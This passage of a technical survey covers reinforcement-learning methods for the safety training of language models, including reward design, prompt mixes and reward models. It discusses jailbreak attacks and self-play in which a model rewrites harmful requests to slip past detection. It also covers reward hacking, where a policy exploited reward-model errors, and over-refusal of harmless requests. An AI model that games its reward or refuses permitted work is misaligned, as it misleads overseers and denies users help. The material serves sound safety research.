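$$r = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(\text{GRM}(x,y)) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

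The factor $r_f$ is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. On harmful prompts the reward does not depend on helpfulness, so a blank answer in the right format receives the maximum reward.

### Whether to use reinforcement learning at all

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives. They ran each at all five harmful shares, on the same prompts and with matched compute:

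- Supervised fine-tuning on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt.
- A version of DPO with an added imitation term. GRM ranked eight responses to each prompt, which gave four pairs.
- GRPO with the same reward models but no reasoning, either in the warm-up or afterwards.

TARS had the best trade-off between defence success and compliance with XSTest's safe prompts. GRPO without reasoning did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reasoning, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed more than reasoning did. Raising the share of harmful prompts made both GRPO variants safer but hardly changed the models trained by SFT or DPO. SFT with reasoning was safer than GRPO without reasoning against GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights, but less safe against PAIR, which needs only the model's replies.

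Supervised fine-tuning may have been at a disadvantage here, since it could only imitate what DeepSeek-R1 had written, while GRPO received a safety score for every response. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, show how much the demonstrations matter. They fine-tuned two reasoning models on three sets of safety demonstrations, and also trained the same models with REINFORCE++ on the prompts of the best set, STAR-1. A general reward model scored the responses. They also tested CPO, a method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. Both safety benchmarks run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

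| Training | AttaQ, R1-Distill-7B | AIR-Bench, R1-Distill-7B | AttaQ, Qwen3-8B | AIR-Bench, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE++ on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

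REINFORCE++ scored highest in every column, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 is only 0.02 to 0.07. The gap between the best and worst demonstration sets is several times larger. Fine-tuning on the SafeChain demonstrations made Qwen3-8B much less safe.

Demonstrations also have to suit the model. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek distillation's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than the DeepSeek distillation and finished below it. Jia and colleagues suspect that the gains differed because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses, and they found that the distilled model assigned these responses higher probabilities than Granite did. Policy-gradient training avoids the mismatch because the model learns from its own responses.

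*Beyond SFT* reports no measure of over-refusal. AIR-Bench scores are the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The evidence that REINFORCE++ did not harm other abilities comes from mathematics and science tests. REINFORCE++ raised the distilled model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 46.3% to 49.5%, while fine-tuning on R2D-R1 lowered it to 39.6%. On Qwen3-8B, though, REINFORCE++ slightly lowered the score on graduate-level science questions, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not lower it.

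*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained three ordinary instruction-tuned models to follow a written safety policy and measured over-refusal as well as safety. Two of its baselines were supervised fine-tuning on safe demonstrations and GRPO with a reward model that had access to the policy. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average attack success rate over four benchmarks fell from 31.5% to 8.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 7.5% with GRPO. Both also increased over-refusal, with compliance on XSTest falling from 94.4% to about 82%. Mathematics accuracy differed much more, dropping from 53.4% to 40.4% after supervised fine-tuning but only to 52.4% after GRPO. On the other two models, GRPO was again about as safe as supervised fine-tuning and kept XSTest compliance about six points higher.

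A developer with good demonstrations from a compatible model can get most of the safety benefit without reinforcement learning. The stronger reasons to use reinforcement learning are to preserve the model's other abilities and to train for safety when no such demonstrations exist.

### How much supervised training to do first

Kim and colleagues deliberately used a light warm-up of three passes through the data at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. They also tried a heavy one of six passes at $10^{-4}$. The heavy warm-up taught the model more polished reasoning about safety, but after GRPO the resulting models covered a narrower and worse range of trade-offs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity. The lightly trained model produced more varied responses for GRPO to select from, including more ways of being helpful on harmless prompts.

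Skipping demonstrations altogether can also go wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give a reasoning model a tool for looking up safety rules and train it to decide when to use the tool. Training starts with about 3,400 prompts with demonstrations and continues with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the average share of safe responses on five safety benchmarks, followed by the average over-refusal rate on five others, in percent:

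| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with the tool | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7 / 6.0 | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.0 / 16.3 | 98.9 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 / 5.1 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8 / 5.9 | 97.7 / 28.4 | 97.6 / 17.0 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

Access to the rules accounts for most of the gain in safety but also causes a lot of over-refusal. The demonstrations remove some of that over-refusal, and reinforcement learning removes most of the rest.

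Wang and colleagues then removed the tool and trained the same three models by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations. At every size, this left a safety gap of more than 10 points below scores near 99%. That could still be a sizeable improvement on the untrained models, but it is much worse than *Beyond SFT* would suggest. In that paper, Jia and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B and found that it beat supervised fine-tuning.

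Jia and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues compared it with a pipeline that uses both. Reinforcement learning could therefore do better than supervised fine-tuning alone but worse than the two combined. Several other differences between the experiments probably matter as well.

The most important property of the starting model may be how often it answers the hardest prompts safely. Before training, Qwen3-4B responded safely to 96% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, which are plain harmful requests, but to only 27% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. There were probably many WildJailbreak-style prompts to which it almost never responded safely, and a group of responses that are all unsafe provides no training signal for GRPO. If demonstrations raise the chance of a safe response from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight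 contains both safe and unsafe responses rises from 8% to 83%.

The update rules and rewards also differ. Without the tool, Wang and colleagues' variant is ordinary GRPO, because it only changes GRPO by reweighting responses based on whether they used the tool. Their safety reward on harmful prompts was binary. Jia and colleagues used graded scores and the batch-wide baseline of REINFORCE++, so groups in which every response was unsafe could still provide a training signal.

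The prompts and tests also favoured a good result in *Beyond SFT*. In that paper, Jia and colleagues used the STAR-1 prompts, apparently without the separate set of harmless ones that accompanies them. This should push a model harder towards refusal than Wang and colleagues' training prompts, only 27% of which were harmful. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test targeted adversarial attacks, where a lack of safe samples would hurt most. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each one matters.

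Chen and colleagues test this more directly on Qwen3-8B. Their safety error is the average of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on XSTest. GRPO alone lowered this error from 19.6% to 15.5%, and supervised fine-tuning combined with GRPO lowered it to 12.5%. In an ablation of their own method, the supervised safe answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%.

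Training on demonstrations can also come after reinforcement learning. *CHASE* (2026) starts with GRPO, which leaves the model refusing difficult harmful prompts only some of the time. To make the refusals consistent, the developers then sample many responses to each prompt from this model, keep the best confirmed refusal, and fine-tune the model on those refusals. They also include helpful answers to harmless prompts, because this supervised stage would otherwise cause over-refusal.

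Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order at a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and safety examples make up 1.6% of the supervised data for its safety teacher model. To produce each example, a model with the safety policy in its prompt writes several responses, and a judge discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A second model then rewrites the reasoning so that it doesn't recite the policy. Training omits the policy from the prompt, so the model has to learn to apply it without seeing it. Reflection AI repeated the process in rounds, adding prompts the latest version had failed on.

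Light training can be combined with careful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained for three passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, lower than in TARS, but cleaned their data heavily. TARS shows the harm of training a small model too heavily on demonstrations, but offers little evidence about the value of improving them.

### The mix of harmful and harmless prompts

In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts with the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum and response length collapsed. The model had stopped reasoning and refused even harmless requests, an extreme case of a general failure in safety training. This is unsurprising because a stock refusal earns the maximum reward and is easy to learn.

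Adding harmless prompts kept the model from earning full marks with one stock response, because an unhelpful answer to a harmless prompt scores badly. As the share of harmless prompts rose, the model's reasoning grew longer, including on harmful prompts. In an ablation, adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while keeping the models about as safe, with visible gains at harmful shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ordinary instructions can't teach a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as ambiguous prompts can, because the model can recognize ordinary instructions by their vocabulary alone.

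Kim and colleagues also tried changing the reward instead of the mix, using GRM, the general preference model, to score all prompts, including harmful ones. The resulting models lay near the same trade-off curve as those trained with split rewards, but covered less of it. Using GRM throughout with a half-and-half mix gave a shifted but equivalent curve. Split rewards therefore let the developer reach safer points on the curve, with more refusals, but did not improve safety at the same level of helpfulness.

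Supervised training on refusals alone also makes models refuse harmless prompts, and it does so faster. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within thirty. Adding helpful examples restored some of the models' ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the best ratio depended on the model. With 95% helpful examples, the Arabic model ALLaM still refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and wrongly refused 17.7% of harmless ones. Another Arabic model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts at the same ratio, so it needed more refusals in its data.

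The harmful share in the reinforcement-learning stage varies widely between projects. All three in this table trained on both kinds of prompt, and the changes are those that took place during reinforcement learning:

| Training | Harmful share | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 27% | safe responses rose from 96.0% to 98.9% | over-refusal fell from 16.3% to 6.0% |
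| Kim and colleagues, TARS | 10% to 90% | safer as the share rose | more refusals as the share rose |
| Reflection AI, Beam's safety teacher | 83% | refusals rose by 8.3%, relative | compliance fell by 10.5%, relative |

The pattern fits what TARS found within a single experiment. Reinforcement learning repaired the over-refusal caused by earlier training when most prompts were harmless, and created some over-refusal when most were harmful. The rewards and models also differ across the studies, so the prompt mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An even split also worked in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which adapted the TARS data into 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and trained Mistral and Qwen models on them with GRPO. The safety reward converged, and the helpfulness reward on OR-Bench prompts rose slightly.

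Beam's loss of compliance was mostly temporary. Reflection AI merged the safety teacher with a model trained for coding and reasoning, which raised compliance with harmless requests by 9.9% but lowered refusals of harmful ones by 4.4%. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. A developer who doesn't plan to merge models afterward would probably want a more balanced mix.

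### Selecting the most useful prompts

Some prompts in any mix are more useful for training than others. Reflection AI drops every reinforcement-learning task that the fine-tuned model already handles reliably, so the samples go to unsolved tasks.

Wu and colleagues rank prompts by how much the written policy changes the model's behaviour. Their method, PolicyAlign, begins by having a strong model read the policy and write many requests that would violate it. For each request $x$, the model in training produces a response $y_S$ without seeing the policy, and a *teacher* produces a response $y_T$ with the policy in its prompt. The teacher starts as a copy of the same model. The score is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the model, without the policy, gives to the two responses:

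$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|y_S|}\log \pi_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_T|}\log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

Suppose the averages are −0.3 for the model's own response and −2.3 for the policy-guided one. The score is then 2, so a typical token in the policy-guided response is about one-seventh as probable as one in the model's own response. If the model would have refused anyway, the two averages are similar and the score is close to zero. Training uses only the requests with the highest scores.

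In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues compared this selection method with random selection under the same training budget. Their method raised the defence success rate from 0.741 to 0.876 on WildJailbreak and from 0.720 to 0.842 on Fortress, another set of adversarial prompts. XSTest compliance was about the same with both, so the extra safety did not come from refusing more harmless prompts.

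The ranking might not work as well with a policy gradient. PolicyAlign trains by *self-distillation*, in which the model samples a response and the loss pulls its distribution towards the teacher's at every token. This gives a direction for improvement even when every sampled response is harmful. GRPO would get no learning signal from such a group, and the requests with the highest scores are those where a safe response is least probable. The most useful prompts for GRPO are more likely to be those on which the model is safe some of the time. A developer could find them by sampling a few responses to each candidate and keeping the prompts that produce both safe and harmful ones, though the hardest cases would then still need demonstrations.

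### Training on prompts the model writes itself

A fixed collection of prompts becomes less useful as the model learns to handle it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use REINFORCE++ to train one model both to write new test prompts and to answer them. Each round starts from a seed request, harmful or harmless with equal probability. The model rewrites a harmful seed to make it harder to recognise as harmful, or a harmless seed to make it look suspicious. It then answers the new prompt without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

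WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The answering role gains reward for a harmless response, and also for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts in the opposite cases. The writing role receives the reverse of these rewards, plus a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. The answering role can't win by refusing everything, because it loses reward when it refuses a harmless prompt. But the reward also favours outright refusal of harmful prompts, so it does not teach safe completions. Liu and colleagues normalise advantages separately for the two roles because their opposing rewards update the same weights.

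They also prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of the game. Suppose that a plain refusal always scores zero and an unsafe response scores below zero. The answering role can then average at least zero by always refusing. At an equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its behaviour, no prompt can produce a score below zero, because the writing role would switch to that prompt. Every response is therefore safe according to the reward model. Actual training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it uses extra reward terms that the idealised game omits.

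In practice, the largest side effect was on the quality of ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o. To protect it, they trained at the same time on 30,000 answers that the starting model had given to harmless and general prompts. The results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were, in percent:

| Training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, adversarial HarmBench | Compliance, XSTest | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
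|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Fixed prompts, with demonstrations | 50.5 | 8.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, with demonstrations | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.3 | 38.1 |
| Self-play, without reasoning or demonstrations | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.7 | 37.7 |

Self-play made the model considerably safer than reinforcement learning on fixed prompts did, with hardly any change in XSTest compliance. The demonstrations restored chat quality but reversed part of the safety gain. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to optimising for the game alone, but that can't be the full explanation, since self-play without written reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% with no demonstrations. Learning to reason in the new format seems to have caused much of the loss on this model. But leaving out the reasoning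 is not a general solution, because on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reduced compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to 52.8%, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

WildGuard supplied the training labels, so the model might have learned to satisfy that specific classifier. Tests with other judges suggest that the improvement is real but smaller in long conversations. For the 14B model trained with demonstrations, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while a multi-turn attack's fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, mainly because the model also had to generate prompts.

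Reinforcement learning can restore much of a model's safety without showing it safe answers to harmful prompts, which bears on whether a warm-up is needed. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose safety training had been removed. It gave harmful responses to 99.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts before self-play and 24.0% afterwards, although the accompanying demonstrations covered only harmless and general requests. The batch-wide baseline of REINFORCE++ may have helped. The instructions that came with the answering role may also have helped by making safe responses common enough to reinforce. However, compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

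## Reward models that give a single score

Every update rule in the REINFORCE family needs a number for each response, which usually comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements. The reward model is normally a language model with one added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a score. The score's meaning depends on the training labels, which can be comparisons between responses, safe/unsafe labels or ratings.

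### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one, so each pair has a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

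$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, the *Bradley-Terry loss*.

Suppose annotators prefer a refusal with useful alternatives to working instructions for breaking into cars. If the reward model gives the refusal 2.0 and the instructions 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotators' choice is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so the wrongly ordered pair gets a correction about 4.5 times as large.

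Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "safe", and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

Differences in score level between prompts matter for the choice of baseline. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 2.0 and 0.5, and the two responses to another score 12.0 and 10.5. RLOO and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the extra 10 points cancel. Subtracting the batch-wide mean of 6.25 would instead make both responses to the second prompt more likely and both responses to the first less likely. This effect is not always serious. In Hu and colleagues' chat experiment, which used a reward model trained on human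 preferences, REINFORCE++ used a batch-wide mean with one response per prompt and matched GRPO.

The gap between two responses' scores predicts how reliably annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1.5, for example, predicts odds of about 4.5 to 1. But the gap indicates little about how much the choice matters. If nearly everyone preferred a polite refusal over a rude one, and nearly everyone preferred a refusal over bomb-making instructions, training would produce similar gaps for both pairs.

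A reward model that gives a single score can be very small. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) computed a safety score from the policy's internal states, using one linear classifier per layer and a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin. They used the score to adjust DPO's preference labels during training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of unsafe output fell from 26.1% to 5.9%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary DPO. A version that kept sampling new responses and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 4.8%, but took over 300 times as much computation. These results come from DPO, so they don't show how reliable such a small model would be as the target of a policy gradient, which searches much harder for responses that the reward model overrates.

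### Safe/unsafe labels and ratings

A *pointwise* safety model gives a score $r$ to one response at a time. Annotators label each response safe or unsafe, and training usually treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that the response is safe. *Regression* reward models also score single responses, but are trained to predict a rating $s$, for example from 0 (useless) to 4 (perfectly helpful).

| Reward model | Label | Usual loss | Comparable between prompts |
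|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | which of two responses is better | $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ | no |
| Pointwise classifier | safe or unsafe | $-\log \sigma(r)$ if safe, $-\log(1 - \sigma(r))$ if unsafe | yes |
| Regression | a rating | $(r - s)^2$ | yes |

An absolute score lets a developer set a threshold, and it works well with a batch-wide baseline. But a safe/unsafe label can't rank two safe responses, such as a bare refusal and one with good advice. Any difference between their scores is likely to be noise, which GRPO can magnify.

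Safety models can also learn from pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains its safety reward model, based on Llama3-8B, on expert annotators' preferences between responses to adversarial prompts. Its helpfulness model, based on Llama3-70B, learns from general preference data. Pairwise preferences can distinguish between two responses that are both acceptable, or both unsafe to different degrees.

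### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a large training run that used both kinds. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, so that the reward model would not simply learn to like long ones. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. (An appendix instead describes both models as trained on ranked responses, which conflicts with the main account.)

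DeepSeek's helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while its safety model also scores the written reasoning. Each prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scores its responses. DeepSeek therefore doesn't have to choose how to weight safety against helpfulness, but a response to a safety prompt gets no reward for being useful.

DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage. With longer training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell, because the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model.

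The finished model was not especially safe on its own. DeepSeek tested it on 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also tested a deployed version with a *risk control system*, in which DeepSeek-V3 reviews conversations that contain words from a watch list and can withdraw the answer. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, followed by the share of refusals, in percent:

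| System | Plain questions | With jailbreak instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 / 8.1 | 36.4 / 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 / 5.6 | 85.9 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5 / 27.3 | 4.3 / 87.3 |

The journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), rates the model's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek reports no run without the safety reward, so its effect can't be measured from these figures. They do show that a separate safety reward model trained on over 100,000 examples does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks. Part of the reason may be that the reinforcement-learning data had only 12,000 harmlessness prompts, compared with 66,000 helpfulness prompts.

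### Bradley-Terry and regression on the same data

Comparisons and ratings usually come from different data sets, so it is hard to tell whether a reward model is better because of its loss or its data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose between the two responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie.

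The comparisons contained information that the ratings did not. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Agreement among annotators was only moderate at first, with a weighted kappa (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.489. Discarding outlying votes, and then the pairs on which annotators remained divided, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

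Wang and colleagues tried two losses that use the strength of preference $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The *margin* loss, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, requires a wider gap between the two scores for a stronger preference. The *scaled* loss, $-m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, gives stronger preferences more weight without setting a target for the gap. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1.5, the ordinary loss is 0.20, the margin loss 1.70 and the scaled loss 0.60.

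All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, measures how often a reward model prefers the right response. Its safety category pits refusals against compliant answers. Accuracy in percent:

| Training | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 | 90.5 |
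| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 95.1 |

The last row extends the weight change from the regression model to the final model well past the end of training, with an extrapolation factor of 1.52. Neither type of label is clearly better when the loss uses all the information in it, and combining the two works best. But the differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its RewardBench score, so gaps of less than a point mean little.

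The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test responses, while the regression model's scores were mostly between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering data by a fixed threshold and Bradley-Terry for reinforcement learning, where accuracy matters most.

They then used the best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) and four responses per prompt raised its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. With the same reward model, PPO reached 58.6, and the best form of DPO reached 52.9. Average response length grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters with REINFORCE, but it also led on AlpacaEval 2 when scores were corrected for length, with 57.6% against PPO's 43.8%.

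This is strong evidence that a single learned score can greatly improve an instruction-tuned model, but not evidence about safety training, because the prompts and responses contain no unsafe content and none of these chat benchmarks measures harm. The reward models presumably do well on RewardBench's safety category in large part because of what the Llama model had already learned about refusals.

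The follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), kept the scaled loss and also trained *generative* reward models, which write a critique of the response before scoring it. This failed when training started from an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model and worked only when it started from one trained to reason. Critiques make a score easier to check, but writing them takes far more computation than producing a score alone, and a policy-gradient run needs a score for every sampled response.

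### One reward model for each kind of harm

A safety data set may contain thousands of requests about common crimes and few about rarer harms, so a single reward model trained on all of it may judge the rarer harms badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DR-IRL, which trains a separate reward model for each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics.

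Each category has 1,000 harmful instructions. A language model writes a refusal for each, preceded by a few very short reasoning steps. The reward models learn from these demonstrations by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. For each instruction $x$, the current policy writes its own response $\tilde{y}$, and the update raises the score of the demonstration $y$ relative to that of $\tilde{y}$, along $\nabla r(x,y) - \nabla r(x,\tilde{y})$. The policy then shifts towards responses that the reward model favours, and the process repeats. The pairs need no labelling because the method assumes that the demonstration is always the better response.

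Training the final policy uses GRPO with one change. DR-IRL multiplies the advantages for each prompt by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\sigma(\delta(x))}{\sigma(\bar{\delta})} \cdot \alpha^M$$

$\delta(x)$ measures how much the policy's response differs from the demonstrated refusal. A language model splits both texts into short statements, a text encoder finds the closest match for each statement in the refusal, and $\delta(x)$ is one minus the average similarity of these matches. $\bar{\delta}$ is the mean of $\delta(x)$ over the category. The factor $\alpha^M$ is the same for the whole category. It compares the average score gap between demonstrations and policy responses after outliers are removed with the average gap before they are removed.

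In effect, the prompts that the policy is furthest from refusing get more weight. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a focus on the hardest cases, but they also write that a larger coefficient marks an easier sample. The adjustment is mild. In a category with an average $\delta$ of 0.4, a prompt at 0.7 gets a factor of 1.12 and a prompt at 0.1 gets 0.88. With similarities between 0 and 1, this part of the coefficient always lies between 0.68 and 1.46.

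In the results below, StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreak methods on a scale from 0 to 1. WildChat is the percentage of highly toxic requests the model refuses, and GSM8k is accuracy on school mathematics. "GRPO" uses a mix of preference data on helpfulness, safety and jailbreaks. "Seven reward models" is DR-IRL without the difficulty coefficient.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | GSM8k |
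|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.405 | 47.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 0.811 | 55.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven reward models | 0.892 | 67.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full DR-IRL | 0.936 | 74.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, untrained | 0.381 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GRPO | 0.516 | 56.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B, seven reward models | 0.596 | 72.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, full DR-IRL | 0.880 | 81.5 | 89.7 |

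The step from GRPO to seven reward models also changes the training data, but a further comparison on Llama isolates the benefit of the categories. With a single reward model, the full method scored 0.918 on StrongReject, refused 71.5% of the WildChat requests, and used about 100 GPU-hours instead of 120. Splitting by category therefore accounts for roughly a seventh of the StrongReject gain over GRPO. That share may be partly noise, since the full method's XSTest score is 97.9% in this comparison and 99% in the main results.

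The difficulty coefficient varies so little that it is hard to believe it alone raised Qwen from 0.596 to 0.880. The same change added 0.044 on Llama, and adding the coefficient to PPO and DPO gave gains of about 0.08 each, which seem more plausible.

DR-IRL also rewards a narrow idea of safety. Its demonstrations are all refusals, including one for "How can a thief enter a house without a key?", which should get a general answer about home security. Another demonstration responds to a claim that rural children are less intelligent by citing a "language barrier". Cheng and colleagues use XSTest only to count refusals and don't measure over-refusal, so the method may well have made the models refuse too much.

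### The case for one score and the case against

A single score is practical because the developer trains one reward model, keeps one in memory and has no weights to tune. HelpSteer2 had to search for weights to combine its regression model's predictions of five qualities into one score, and that model still performed slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone. In TARS, using a single preference model for all prompts gave nearly the same trade-offs as using separate rewards.

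A more principled argument for a single score is that comparing whole responses captures judgements people can often make without being able to write down a rule, such as whether a partial answer to a particular request is better than a refusal. When annotators prefer a refusal with useful advice to a bare one, the reward model learns a distinction that a safe/unsafe label leaves out. DeepSeek-R1 and DR-IRL lose this advantage because they split the prompts between reward models and score harmful requests only for safety.

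A single score doesn't show how the reward model trades safety against helpfulness. Suppose that, for the question about car thieves, the full answer has a safety score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, while the refusal with alternatives scores 1 and 0.6. An annotator who weights the two scores equally prefers the refusal, by 1.6 to 0.9. One who gives safety a weight of only 0.2 prefers the full answer, by 0.9 to 0.8. If annotators split evenly between these views, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives both responses the same reward, so the policy gradient doesn't favor a considerate refusal over working instructions for car theft.

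Discarding disputed pairs, as HelpSteer2 did, makes the labels more consistent but would probably remove many of the borderline cases that matter most for safety training. Detailed instructions for annotators help, but they build a particular order of priorities into the scores. HelpSteer2's guidelines put following the user's instructions first, which is reasonable for harmless prompts but would be dangerous for harmful ones. Labelling errors can also make a model refuse too much, as happened with a human-labelled baseline at OpenAI.

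A single score also makes the safety policy hard to change. If a developer moves from plain refusals to safe completions, many old comparisons become wrong. The labels don't show whether an annotator chose a response for its safety or its usefulness, so someone has to judge the pairs again. Automated labelling makes this easier; DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs took at least 264,000 machine judgements. Even then, the new reward model would still combine safety and usefulness in one number, so the developer would have to retrain it to adjust the balance.

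## Building the reward from written rules

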